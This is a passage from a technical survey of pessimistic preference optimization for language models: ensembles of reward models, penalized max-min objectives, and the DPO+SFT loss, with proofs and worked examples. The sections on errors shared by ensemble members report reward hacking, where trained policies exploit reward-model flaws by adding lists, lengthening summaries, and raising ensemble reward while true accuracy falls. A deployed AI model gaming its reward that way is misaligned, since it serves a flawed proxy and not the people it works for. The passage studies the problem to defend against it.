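$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}(r,\pi)=\mathbb E\left[\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

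The logarithmic term is the policy's implicit reward gap, as in DPO. If the pairs cover every possible response, the loss is zero only for $\pi_r$, the policy that ordinary RLHF would find for $r$. One can score all the pairs in advance, and training doesn't require sampling from the policy.

For a list of reward models, the pessimistic version minimizes

$$\min_k\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}(r_k,\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

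The first term matches the policy to the closest model, not the worst one. The pessimism comes from the second term, a KL penalty in the reverse of the usual direction, which grows when the policy gives little probability to responses that the reference policy favours.

A theorem is meant to link this loss to the max-min problem. Under a single reward $r_k$, the largest improvement over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that any policy can achieve, after subtracting the usual KL penalty, is $\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_{r_k})]$. Fisch and colleagues swap the maximum and the minimum and conclude that the max-min policy is the $\pi_{r_k}$ with the smallest such improvement. The loss relaxes this result by letting the policy match a listed model only approximately.

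Swapping the max and min requires a convex set of rewards, and a list of two or more different models isn't convex. Suppose there are two responses, a uniform reference policy, and two models that score the responses $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The max-min policy is the reference policy, with a worst-case value of 0. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy for either model has a worst-case value of −1.09, so applying the theorem to this list gives the wrong policy.

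The fix is to add every weighted average of the listed models, which makes the set convex. This leaves each policy's worst-case value unchanged because the lead is linear in the reward. The max-min policy is then the ordinary RLHF policy for one weighted average $\sum_k w_k r_k$, with weights that minimize the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to that policy. Finding the weights is a convex problem with only $K-1$ unknowns, though each evaluation requires estimating a normalizing sum over all responses.

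The theorem's logic holds with a single reward model. The loss is then pessimistic over the convex set of rewards whose gaps are close enough to that model's in mean square.

### A test with biased preferences

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on the TL;DR summarization dataset with a planted length bias. They trained an "oracle" reward model and used it to relabel every comparison and later to score the policies. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The ensemble had five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time.

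The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of all pairs, so the most misleading training sets were those that favoured short summaries. In training sets where the longer summary won at most half the time, every method that used distillation beat DPO and IPO (a variant of DPO meant to be more robust). The ensemble generally did best on these sets. Distilling from a single model did best when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time.

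The ensemble seems to have helped by giving the policy a better reward to match, probably not by guarding against its worst member. On data that favoured short summaries, the policy often matched a model with the opposite bias. The researchers also knew which bias to vary. When they instead built an ensemble from checkpoints of one reward model's training run, they saw no gain.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no planted bias, the ensemble won 65.8% of comparisons against the model from before preference training, a single distilled reward model won 65.6%, and DPO won 64.2%. Distillation accounted for nearly all of the ensemble's small improvement over DPO.

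### An ensemble of DPO policies

Barla and colleagues get disagreement from the data itself. Their method, PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), splits the comparisons into $L$ disjoint parts and trains a policy $\pi_\ell$ on each with a modified DPO loss. It then takes the lowest implicit reward for each response:

$$r^-(x,y)=\beta\min_{\ell\le L}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\ell(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-m_\ell(x)\right].$$

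The offset $m_\ell(x)$ is the average log-ratio of $\pi_\ell$ over the responses to the same prompt in the other parts of the data. Subtracting it makes those responses the baseline.

PEPO's output is the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized value under $r^-$, but nobody has to run reinforcement learning to get it. Substituting $r^-$ into the formula for the optimal policy cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

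$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \min_{\ell\le L}\ \pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-m_\ell(x)}.$$

One can sample from this policy without computing the normalizing sum. If the offsets are equal, one can draw responses from $\pi_1$ and accept each with probability $\min_\ell\pi_\ell(y\mid x)/\pi_1(y\mid x)$ until one is accepted. Sampling takes longer when the members disagree.

Suppose PEPO divides the running example into two halves, with two of C's wins in one half and its third win and only loss in the other. The second half gives C no lead over B, so C's minimum is 0. If A wins 35 of 50 comparisons in each half, A's minimum stays at 0.85, and the learner prefers A.

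If C had won all four comparisons, it would look better in both halves, and taking the minimum alone wouldn't help. The modified loss handles this by lowering each estimate, counting $w$ wins in $n$ comparisons as a win rate of $w/(n+2)$. C's two wins out of two in each half then count as 50%, level with B, while A's estimate falls only to 0.72.

Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for finite sets of $X$ prompts and $Y$ responses per prompt. With about $3.5\log(XY^2/\delta)$ members and rewards between 0 and $R$, the shortfall relative to a comparator is at most

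$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R}\,X\,Y^2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

where $C^*$ is the comparator's coverage by the policy that generated the data. The learner doesn't need to know that policy, which is useful for datasets like UltraFeedback. The proof has a gap for responses that nobody compared. The DPO loss leaves their probability undetermined, so every member could favour the same one. The guarantee therefore needs an extra rule that gives such responses a low score.

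The experiments also depart considerably from what the theorem requires. For one prompt with three responses and $\delta=5\%$, the theorem requires 19 ensemble members. For responses of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, it requires more than 74,000. Barla and colleagues used two to four. They also used the same shift for every pair, so the shift no longer corrected for small counts.

Most of Barla and colleagues' language-model results use a faster approximation, because exact sampling rejected nearly every response after a few epochs. Evaluating 805 prompts on one GPU took about 80 hours with exact sampling, compared with 1.25 hours with the approximation. The approximation takes the minimum of the members' probabilities for each possible next token, then rescales before choosing one. They argue that this is even more pessimistic than the exact rule, but rescaling at every token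 can erase the penalty for disagreement. Suppose two members each give X and Y a 50% chance of starting a response. After X they agree on the rest, but after Y one member splits its probability 90–10 between two continuations and the other splits it 10–90. The exact rule starts with Y only 17% of the time, while the approximation still does so half the time.

The approximation still did well. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell, while PEPO's, with a large enough ensemble, rose and levelled off. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, against 70.7% for the method of Huang and colleagues and 69.7% for the DPO+SFT loss, which adds an imitation term to DPO. With Mistral 7B, the figures were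 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Using more than two ensemble members made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each member was trained on less data.

### Errors that every member shares

A finite set of reward models is pessimistic only where the models disagree. Suppose each model's reward is $r^*$ plus a shared error $h$ and an error of its own. The shared error raises the policy's apparent worst-case lead over the baseline by the average of $h$ under the policy minus its average under the baseline. Adding more such models doesn't reduce this, and neither does taking a weighted average of them, because the average also contains $h$. Training therefore favours responses with a large $h$.

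*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. The scores would be the same if the true quality of each response were higher by $h$ and every model's error were lower by $h$, so agreement among the models isn't evidence that they are right.

Eisenstein and colleagues had already seen such errors in 2023. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each. These reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. On TL;DR, they used the mean score of five reward models to choose among sampled summaries. The chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 90% of the time when the models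 had different pretraining and 87.3% when they shared it. Summaries chosen by a single model won 85.3% of the time on average. Using the minimum score did worse overall than the other rules for combining scores, though it was slightly ahead of the mean for smaller models on TL;DR. PEPO's members share one frozen network and train only small adapters, so they probably inherit common errors from pretraining.

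Even when the reward models were pretrained differently, the ensemble didn't prevent reward hacking. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% did. Summaries on TL;DR doubled in length. All the reward models gave higher scores to these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues were therefore less optimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues, whose preference labels were synthetic.

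Independent evaluation can expose this kind of failure. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences. The PaLM 2 scores revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as policies moved further from the reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern in a model trained on the combined judgements of several evaluators. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, the model's accuracy improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

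Afrin and Shihab measured how much independent information an ensemble contains. In one test, four learned judges provided only about as much as 1.5 independent ones. In another, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum score was correct on 10.8% of problems, and choosing the one with the highest mean score was correct on 10.0%, a difference of one problem. The best single judge's choices were correct on 7.5%.

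But a fresh judge also makes errors. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which have no answer key to show which judge is right.

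## Replacing the confidence constraint with a penalty

Instead of shortening the list of plausible rewards, one can let the adversary choose any reward in the class $\mathcal G$ and charge it for fitting the data badly. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal G}\ \Big[V(r,\pi)+\frac{\ell(r)}{\alpha}\Big].$$

The *penalty weight* $\alpha$ sets how cheap a bad fit is. A large $\alpha$ lets the adversary lower the policy's lead a long way, so the learner is very pessimistic. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the adversary has to choose $\hat r$, and the learner becomes greedy. (Cen and colleagues write $J$ instead of $V$ because they require every reward to average zero under the baseline, which makes the two equal.)

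Zhan and colleagues suggested this form as a practical substitute for their FREEHAND algorithm but gave no guarantee for it. It doesn't require checking whether a reward lies inside the confidence set or knowing the lowest achievable loss. An unbiased estimate of the reward network's gradient needs only one response from the policy, one from the baseline and one recorded comparison.

The search for the worst reward is still non-convex in the network's weights, though. In the satisfiability example, every reward fits the data equally well, so the penalty is the same for all of them and the problem is as hard as it was with the constraint.

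### Why any fixed weight gives a lower bound

Subtracting the constant $\ell(\hat r)/\alpha$ doesn't change which policy is best, so define the penalized value as

$$P_\alpha(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal G}\Big[V(r,\pi)+\frac{\ell(r)-\ell(\hat r)}{\alpha}\Big].$$

For any reward in the confidence set $\mathcal R_\zeta$, the penalty is at most $\zeta/\alpha$. Hence $P_\alpha(\pi)\le V(r,\pi)+\zeta/\alpha$ for every such reward, including the worst one, and

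$$\underline V(\pi)\ \ge\ P_\alpha(\pi)-\frac{\zeta}{\alpha}.$$

This is *weak duality*. The argument does not depend on the shape of $\mathcal G$, so it holds for neural networks, provided the search finds the minimum. The term $\zeta/\alpha$ is the same for every policy, so maximizing $P_\alpha$ maximizes this lower bound for any $\zeta$.

Under the hard constraint, the learner was never worse than the baseline in KL-regularized value, but with the penalty this holds only approximately. If $r^*$ fits worse than $\hat r$ by at most $\zeta$, the same chain of inequalities as before shows that the learner is at most $\zeta/\alpha$ worse than the baseline. ATAC, which also uses a penalty, has a similar term in its guarantee.

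When the class isn't convex, the bound can be loose at every $\alpha$. Suppose the class contains only $\hat r$ and a second reward whose loss is 3 higher. A policy leads the baseline by 1 under $\hat r$ and trails it by 1 under the second reward. With $\zeta=2$, the confidence set contains only $\hat r$, so the worst-case lead is 1. The penalty's best lower bound is $-1/3$, at $\alpha=1.5$.

### Subtracting a variance instead of a standard deviation

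A one-dimensional case shows how the two problems differ. Suppose a policy's lead over the baseline has best-fit estimate $m$ and standard error $s$, and the likelihood loss is quadratic, so that lowering the lead by $u$ raises $\ell$ by $u^2/(2s^2)$. The constraint allows $u$ to reach $s\sqrt{2\zeta}$. Under the penalty, the adversary minimizes $m-u+u^2/(2\alpha s^2)$ and picks $u=\alpha s^2$. The results are

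$$\text{constraint: } m-s\sqrt{2\zeta},\qquad\qquad \text{penalty: } m-\frac{\alpha s^2}{2}.$$

The constraint subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, and the penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance. In the running example, with B as the baseline, the standard error of C's lead is 5.3 times that of A's, so the variance is 28 times as large. A penalty with a fixed $\alpha$ therefore penalizes poorly covered policies more heavily, relative to well-covered ones, than the constraint does.

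The lower bound $P_\alpha-\zeta/\alpha$ equals the constrained value only when $\alpha=\sqrt{2\zeta}/s$. At $\zeta=2$ that is 9.2 for the policy that always answers A and 1.7 for the policy that always answers C:

| Policy | Worst case over the set | Lower bound, $\alpha=9.2$ | Lower bound, $\alpha=1.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.35 |
| Always C | −1.21 | −5.23 | −1.21 |

No single penalty weight reproduces the constrained value of every policy. If the class is convex, the weight that makes the bound exact for the constrained problem's best policy does reproduce that policy. But that weight depends on the best policy's standard error, which nobody knows before solving the problem.

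Cen and colleagues describe the penalized problem as a max-min problem over a confidence set whose radius depends on the policy. For each policy, the two problems have the same worst reward, but their objectives differ because the confidence-set objective leaves out the term $\ell(r)/\alpha$, which varies from policy to policy. In the quadratic case, the confidence-set objective ranks policies by $m-\alpha s^2$ instead of $m-\alpha s^2/2$. At $\alpha=0.3$, it ranks always answering A above always answering C, while the penalized objective ranks C above A.

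The soft minimum in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* comes from a similar penalty. For each response, the adversary can shift the reward distribution toward low values, with a penalty of $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the original distribution. For a normal distribution, the soft minimum is exactly $m-s^2/(2\tau)$, so $1/\tau$ corresponds to $\alpha$.

The paper sets $\tau$ equal to $\beta$, the KL weight on the policy, which leaves one fewer parameter to tune. But it acknowledges that the two parameters serve different purposes, and I see no reason for a developer to expect one value to suit both. Unlike the likelihood penalty, the paper's method also needs an estimate of $s^2$, and with five reward models the standard error of that estimate is about 71% of the variance.

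### What the weight means in comparisons

Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\alpha$ has a concrete meaning. For any reward gap $z$,

$$\alpha z=\alpha\log\sigma(z)-\alpha\log\sigma(-z),$$

so adding $\alpha z$ to the likelihood loss has the same effect as turning $\alpha$ of the policy's wins over the baseline into losses. The adversary then fits a reward to the altered data by maximum likelihood.

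With $\alpha=1$, the policy that always answers C reduces C's record from 3 wins in 4 to 2 in 4, and C's worst reward then equals B's. For the policy that always answers A, 70 wins become 69, and A's worst reward is still 0.80 above B's. For a policy that answers C with probability $p$, the penalty removes $\alpha p$ of C's wins. If $\alpha p$ exceeds 3, the penalty removes more wins than C has, and the penalized value is minus infinity unless the class bounds the rewards. The quadratic formula does not capture this because the real loss grows only linearly as C's reward falls.

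If the learner must always answer A or always answer C, it returns to C once $\alpha$ falls below about 0.4, with either the quadratic or the exact loss. A learner that can randomize changes its answer gradually as $\alpha$ falls. The next table uses the exact loss and no KL penalty. Its last column shows how much worse the adversary's chosen reward fits the data than $\hat r$ does, which is directly comparable to a margin $\zeta$.

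| $\alpha$ | A | B | C | Excess loss of the worst reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.05 |
| 9.7 | 94% | 0% | 6% | 2.0 |
| 42 | 48% | 50% | 2% | 8.75 |

At $\alpha=9.7$ the learner chooses the same mixture as under the constraint with $\zeta=2$. Above $\alpha=21$ it starts answering B.

### A guarantee for the penalized problem

Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for the exact solution of the penalized problem, again without assuming convexity. They average the loss over the $N$ comparisons and put a weight $\eta$ on the policy's value, so $\eta=\alpha/N$. The theorem assumes that the true reward is in the class, that all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and that Zhan and colleagues' coverage coefficient $C_r$ is finite for the comparator $\pi^*$. It also needs a finite covering number $\mathcal N$, a measure of the size of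 the class much like the bracketing number. The prescribed weights are

$$\eta=\frac{1}{(1+e^R)^2}\sqrt{\frac{24\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected true reward then falls short of the comparator's by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C_r^2+1)\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}}{4\sqrt N}+\frac{\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]}{\sqrt N}.$$

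The proof starts from the decomposition behind the constrained guarantee. For a reward $r$, let $D_r$ be the comparator's true lead over the baseline minus its lead under $r$. Because $\hat\pi$ maximizes the penalized value and the adversary could have chosen $r^*$, the shortfall is at most

$$\max_{r\in\mathcal G}\Big[D_r+\frac{\ell(r^*)-\ell(r)}{\alpha}\Big]+\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

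Let $\Delta_r$ be the root-mean-square error of $r$'s reward gaps on the data distribution. By the definition of coverage, $D_r\le C_r\Delta_r$. A reward with large errors on the data also tends to fit worse than the truth, and with high probability, for every $r$ at once,

$$\ell(r^*)-\ell(r)\ \le\ 3\log(\mathcal N/\delta)-\frac{2N\Delta_r^2}{(1+e^R)^4}.$$

The bracket is now a linear term in $\Delta_r$ minus a quadratic one, plus a constant. Since $az-bz^2\le a^2/(4b)$ for every $z$, it is at most

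$$\frac{\alpha\,(1+e^R)^4\,C_r^2}{8N}+\frac{3\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{\alpha}.$$

The first term is the cost of pessimism and grows with $\alpha$. The second is the slack from weak duality and shrinks with $\alpha$. A weight of order $\sqrt N$ makes both shrink like $1/\sqrt N$. (One inequality in the published proof is off by a factor of two, which affects the constants but not the scaling.)

The coefficient is squared because the weight is fixed in advance. If the learner knew $C_r$, it could divide the prescribed weight by $C_r$, and the factor $C_r^2+1$ would become $2C_r$, matching the linear dependence in Zhan and colleagues' bound for the hard constraint. Using the prescribed weight amounts to guessing that $C_r=1$. For a comparator with $C_r=10$, this makes the first part of the bound about five times as large as it would be with the adjusted weight. The same thing happens with the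 variance penalty, where a fixed weight multiplies the square of the standard error, which corresponds to $C_r$ here.

For small $C_r$ the constrained bound is also better, because it shrinks to zero with $C_r$ while the penalized bound keeps the slack term.

Like the constrained bound, this one grows exponentially with the reward range. The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is about 22,000 for $R=5$. Part of this is avoidable, because the proof underestimates the smallest slope of $\sigma$ by a factor of $e^R$. With the exact slope, the factor would be the $\kappa$ of the constrained bound, about 150.

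Even in an easy case, the bound is weak at realistic sample sizes. With 60,000 comparisons, $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)=10$, $R=1$ and $C_r=2$, the first term is 0.55, more than half the reward range. The KL term adds another 0.41 if the comparator always gives one response that has probability $e^{-100}$ under the reference policy.

### Sums, averages and inverted weights

Papers define the penalty weight differently, so copying its value from one paper to another can change the strength of pessimism by a factor of thousands.

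| Paper | Likelihood loss | Where the weight sits | Value of $\alpha$ | Raising the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Sum | $\alpha$ on the policy's value | $\alpha$ | More pessimism |
| Liu and colleagues | Average | $\eta$ on the policy's value | $\eta N$ | More pessimism |
| Zhan and colleagues | Sum | $\beta$ on the loss | $1/\beta$ | Less pessimism |

The $\beta$ in the last row is unrelated to the KL weight. Training code usually works on batches, so $\alpha$ also depends on how the code scales the loss. If the code puts a weight $w$ on the value, then $\alpha=wN/b$ when it sums the loss over a batch of $b$ comparisons, and $\alpha=wN$ when it averages over the batch.

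The averaged weight $\eta$ is the share of the dataset that the adversary can turn from wins into losses. Liu and colleagues used $\eta=0.005$, which makes $\alpha$ about 300 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 comparisons.

### Choosing the weight

Theory helps in deciding how the weight should change with the size of the dataset. Cen and colleagues set $\alpha=\sqrt N$ in their theorem for linear rewards, the same rate as in Liu and colleagues' theorem. So with four times as many comparisons, a developer should double $\alpha$, or equivalently halve $\eta$. If $\eta$ stays fixed, pessimism never fades, because $\alpha$ grows as fast as the variance shrinks. Keeping $\alpha$ fixed leaves the slack $\zeta/\alpha$ unchanged however much data is added.

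Theory is much less useful for setting the value of $\eta$ itself. With 60,000 comparisons and $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)=10$, the formula gives $\eta\approx0.0046$ if rewards range over 1 and $\eta\approx0.000003$ if they range over 5. Liu and colleagues used a value close to the first, but they chose it by validation loss. They chose the same $\eta$ for UltraFeedback and for a dataset of roughly 7,000 comparisons, although the $1/\sqrt N$ rule would make $\eta$ about three times as large for the smaller dataset.

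Held-out preferences are a sensible first check, and they can catch a weight so large that the model contradicts clear evidence. They are worse at catching a weight that is too small, because they usually come from the same distribution as the training data and so contain few comparisons involving responses like C. A pessimistic reward also fits a little worse than the best fit by design. A better test is to train policies at several weights and collect fresh judgements of their responses. When the correct answers are known, accuracy can replace these judgements. Cen and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 10 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and reported results for 1.

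One sign of too little pessimism is performance that peaks early and then falls. In the ARC-Challenge experiments, DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after 1,000 of 3,000 training steps, while the penalized method's accuracy stayed level. Liu and colleagues also treat a steady fall in the log-probability of the chosen responses as a sign of overoptimization, and they saw much less of it under their method than under DPO. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their experiments use a single-loss version of the method, obtained by swapping the max and the min, and this loss trains the model to keep that probability high. A fall can also be harmless if the probability moves to better responses than those in the data.

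With too much pessimism, the policy stays close to the baseline even on prompts where the preferences clearly favour something else. If training produces an explicit worst reward, its excess loss is a more direct check for too much pessimism. An excess far above any plausible $\zeta$ means that this reward contradicts good evidence, as in the last row of the $\alpha$ table. For a large network, measuring the excess is as hard as checking the original constraint.

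A developer who does have a margin in mind can adjust the weight during training. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar in ordinary reinforcement learning. It treats a fixed regularization weight as a Lagrange multiplier that is never updated, and replaces the usual sweep over weights with a learned multiplier that rises when the policy isn't robust enough and falls as robustness improves. For preference data, the corresponding rule would lower $\alpha$ when the worst reward's excess loss is above $\zeta$ and raise it when the excess is below, but this again requires choosing $\zeta$. Cen and colleagues leave adaptive rules for $\alpha$ to future work.

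## Reducing the penalized game to a single policy loss

In the penalized problem, the learner must search for a new worst reward for every policy it considers. In May 2024, Liu and colleagues and Cen and colleagues each showed that this search is unnecessary if one picks the reward first and then optimizes the policy against it. Both groups get the DPO loss plus a term that raises the log-probability of the baseline's responses. The added term is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses, so the result is the *DPO+SFT loss*.

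### From the game to the loss

Multiplying the penalized objective by $\alpha$ doesn't change which policy is best, so the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal G}\ \big[\ell(r)+\alpha V(r,\pi)\big].$$

The derivation starts by swapping the max and the min. Writing out the baseline's reward gives the min-max problem

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal G}\ \max_\pi\ \Big[\ell(r)+\alpha J(r,\pi)-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)]\Big].$$

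This swap is the only step that needs special conditions. The rest is algebra.

For a fixed reward, only $J$ depends on the policy. The best policy is $\pi_r$, the one proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and its value is $\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\log Z_r(x)]$. Substituting this value leaves a minimization over rewards alone:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal G}\ \Big[\ell(r)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y)\big]\Big].$$

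The normalizer $Z_r(x)$ is still a sum over every possible text. But the formula behind DPO writes the reward through its own optimal policy, as $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$, and with this substitution the normalizer cancels:

$$\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y)=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The cancellation depends on the baseline, because subtracting the baseline's reward is what put $-r(x,y)$ next to $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. In the likelihood loss the normalizer cancels within each pair, as it does in DPO, so $\ell(r)=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_r)$. The $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the new term doesn't depend on what the learner chooses, so one can drop it. The remaining problem is a minimization over policies:

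$$\min_\pi\ \Big[\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\Big].$$

Liu and colleagues call this method *Regularized Preference Optimization* (RPO). They average the DPO loss over comparisons, so their weight on the SFT term is $\eta\beta$. If the baseline is the chosen responses in the dataset, the SFT term requires no extra forward passes, because DPO already computes their log-probabilities. Any other baseline requires a set of responses from that baseline.

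Other researchers had already combined an imitation term with a preference loss, partly because DPO can lower the probability of the chosen responses. The derivation gives that practice a justification and shows how much pessimism a given coefficient implies. If a developer averages the DPO loss, sets $\beta=0.1$ and adds the SFT loss with a coefficient of 1, then $\eta=1/0.1=10$. Since $\eta$ is the share of the dataset that the adversary can turn from wins into losses, the adversary can reverse ten times as many comparisons as there are, and the result will be close to plain imitation.

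### The same loss from a calibrated reward

Cen and colleagues reach the loss from the other direction, in a method they call *value-incentivized preference optimization* (VPO). They start with reward modelling and change the fit. In the offline version, the learner minimizes

$$\ell(r)+\alpha J^\star(r),\qquad J^\star(r)=\max_\pi J(r,\pi).$$

This favours rewards that explain the preferences but under which no policy can achieve a high value. To fix the reward's arbitrary constant, Cen and colleagues admit only rewards whose average is zero under a fixed *calibration policy* $\pi_{\text{cal}}$:

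$$\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}[r(x,y)]=0.$$

Under this constraint, subtracting the calibration policy's average reward changes nothing, so

$$J^\star(r)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\log Z_r(x)]=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y)\big]=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This is the same cancellation as before, with the calibration policy as the baseline. The constraint then drops out, because every policy with the same support as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is optimal for some reward with a zero average. That reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ shifted by a constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy.

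Chi and colleagues repeat this derivation in their tutorial and, like Cen and colleagues, point out that the added term equals $\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{cal}}\,\|\,\pi)]$ plus a constant. The term grows without bound as the probability $\pi$ assigns to any response that $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ gives approaches zero. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, the term is the reversed KL penalty that Fisch and colleagues add to their distillation loss.

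Cen and colleagues also derive the loss with a separate reward for each token. The loss has the same form, with the log-probability of a response written as a sum over its tokens, so a developer doesn't have to choose between per-token and whole-response rewards before training.

### When the order of max and min can change

The player who moves second has the advantage, so the max-min value is never higher than the min-max value, but it can be lower. Suppose a reward class contains only two rewards, which fit the data equally well. The table shows each policy's lead over the baseline, without a KL penalty.

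| Policy | Lead under reward 1 | Lead under reward 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always S | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Always T | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Best lead available | 2 | 3 | |

If the reward is chosen first, the adversary picks reward 1, which limits the best lead to 2, and the policy responds with T. But T has the worst guarantee of any policy in the table. If the policy is chosen first, S is better than T, and a policy that answers S two-thirds of the time and T one-third of the time is better than both, with a lead of 4/3 under either reward. So the min-max problem has a higher value, 2 instead of 4/3, and leads to the wrong policy.

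Adding the weighted averages of the two rewards fixes this. Five-sixths of reward 1 plus one-sixth of reward 2 gives both S and T a lead of 4/3, so no policy can exceed 4/3 under this average. The max-min and min-max values are now both 4/3.

Liu and colleagues prove the equality in general with a 1953 theorem by the mathematician Ky Fan. It requires the reward class to be *compact*, which roughly means that rewards are bounded and the class contains its own limits, so that a worst reward exists. The objective also has to be *convex-like* in the reward. Writing $\phi(\pi,r)$ for the penalized objective, this means that for any two rewards $r_1,r_2$ in the class and any weight $t$ between 0 and 1, the class contains a reward $r_3$ with

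$$\phi(\pi,r_3)\ \le\ t\,\phi(\pi,r_1)+(1-t)\,\phi(\pi,r_2)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

In a convex class, the weighted average $tr_1+(1-t)r_2$ works as $r_3$, because a policy's value is linear in the reward and the likelihood loss is convex. Rewards that are linear in known features with bounded coefficients satisfy both conditions, but the implicit rewards of neural policies may not. Averaging $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for two policies gives the implicit reward of their rescaled geometric mean, which the network may be unable to represent.

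If the max-min and min-max values are equal, any max-min policy is a best response to the reward that solves the min-max problem. That reward may have other best responses, which need not solve the max-min problem, but the KL term rules them out because the only best response to $r$ is $\pi_r$ when $\beta>0$.

A best response to the worst reward can have a lower penalized value than the max-min policy. In the running example, A beat B in 70 of 100 comparisons and C beat B in 3 of 4. With B as the baseline, $\alpha=1$ and no KL penalty, the worst reward puts both A and C 0.81 above B, so every mixture of A and C is a best response to it, including always answering C. The max-min policy answers A 77% of the time and C 23% of the time, and its penalized value is 0.86, compared with 0.52 for always answering C.

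Cen and colleagues state the result as a *saddle point*. If $\hat r$ solves the VPO reward problem and $\hat\pi$ is the optimal policy for $\hat r$, then $\hat r$ is also the worst penalized reward for $\hat\pi$. This needs proof because $\hat r$ minimizes $\ell(r)+\alpha\max_\pi J(r,\pi)$, in which the policy changes with the reward. By Danskin's theorem, when the best response is unique, the gradient of this maximum at $\hat r$ equals the gradient with the policy fixed at $\hat\pi$. So $\hat r$ also satisfies the first-order condition for a minimum of the fixed-policy objective, and because that objective is convex in $r$, $\hat r$ minimizes it.

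The lemma assumes that a minimizing $\hat r$ exists. The class of zero-average rewards isn't compact, and a single comparison can leave it without a minimizer.

### What the added term does

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with one prompt, three responses and one comparison. The responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and the judge preferred $a$ to $b$. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The DPO loss is then

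$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

which is zero for any policy that sometimes answers $a$ and never answers $b$. One such policy answers $a$ half the time and $c$ half the time. Its expected reward is 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675. The SFT term adds $-\alpha\beta\log\pi(a)$, and the combined loss has its minimum only where $\pi(a)=1$.

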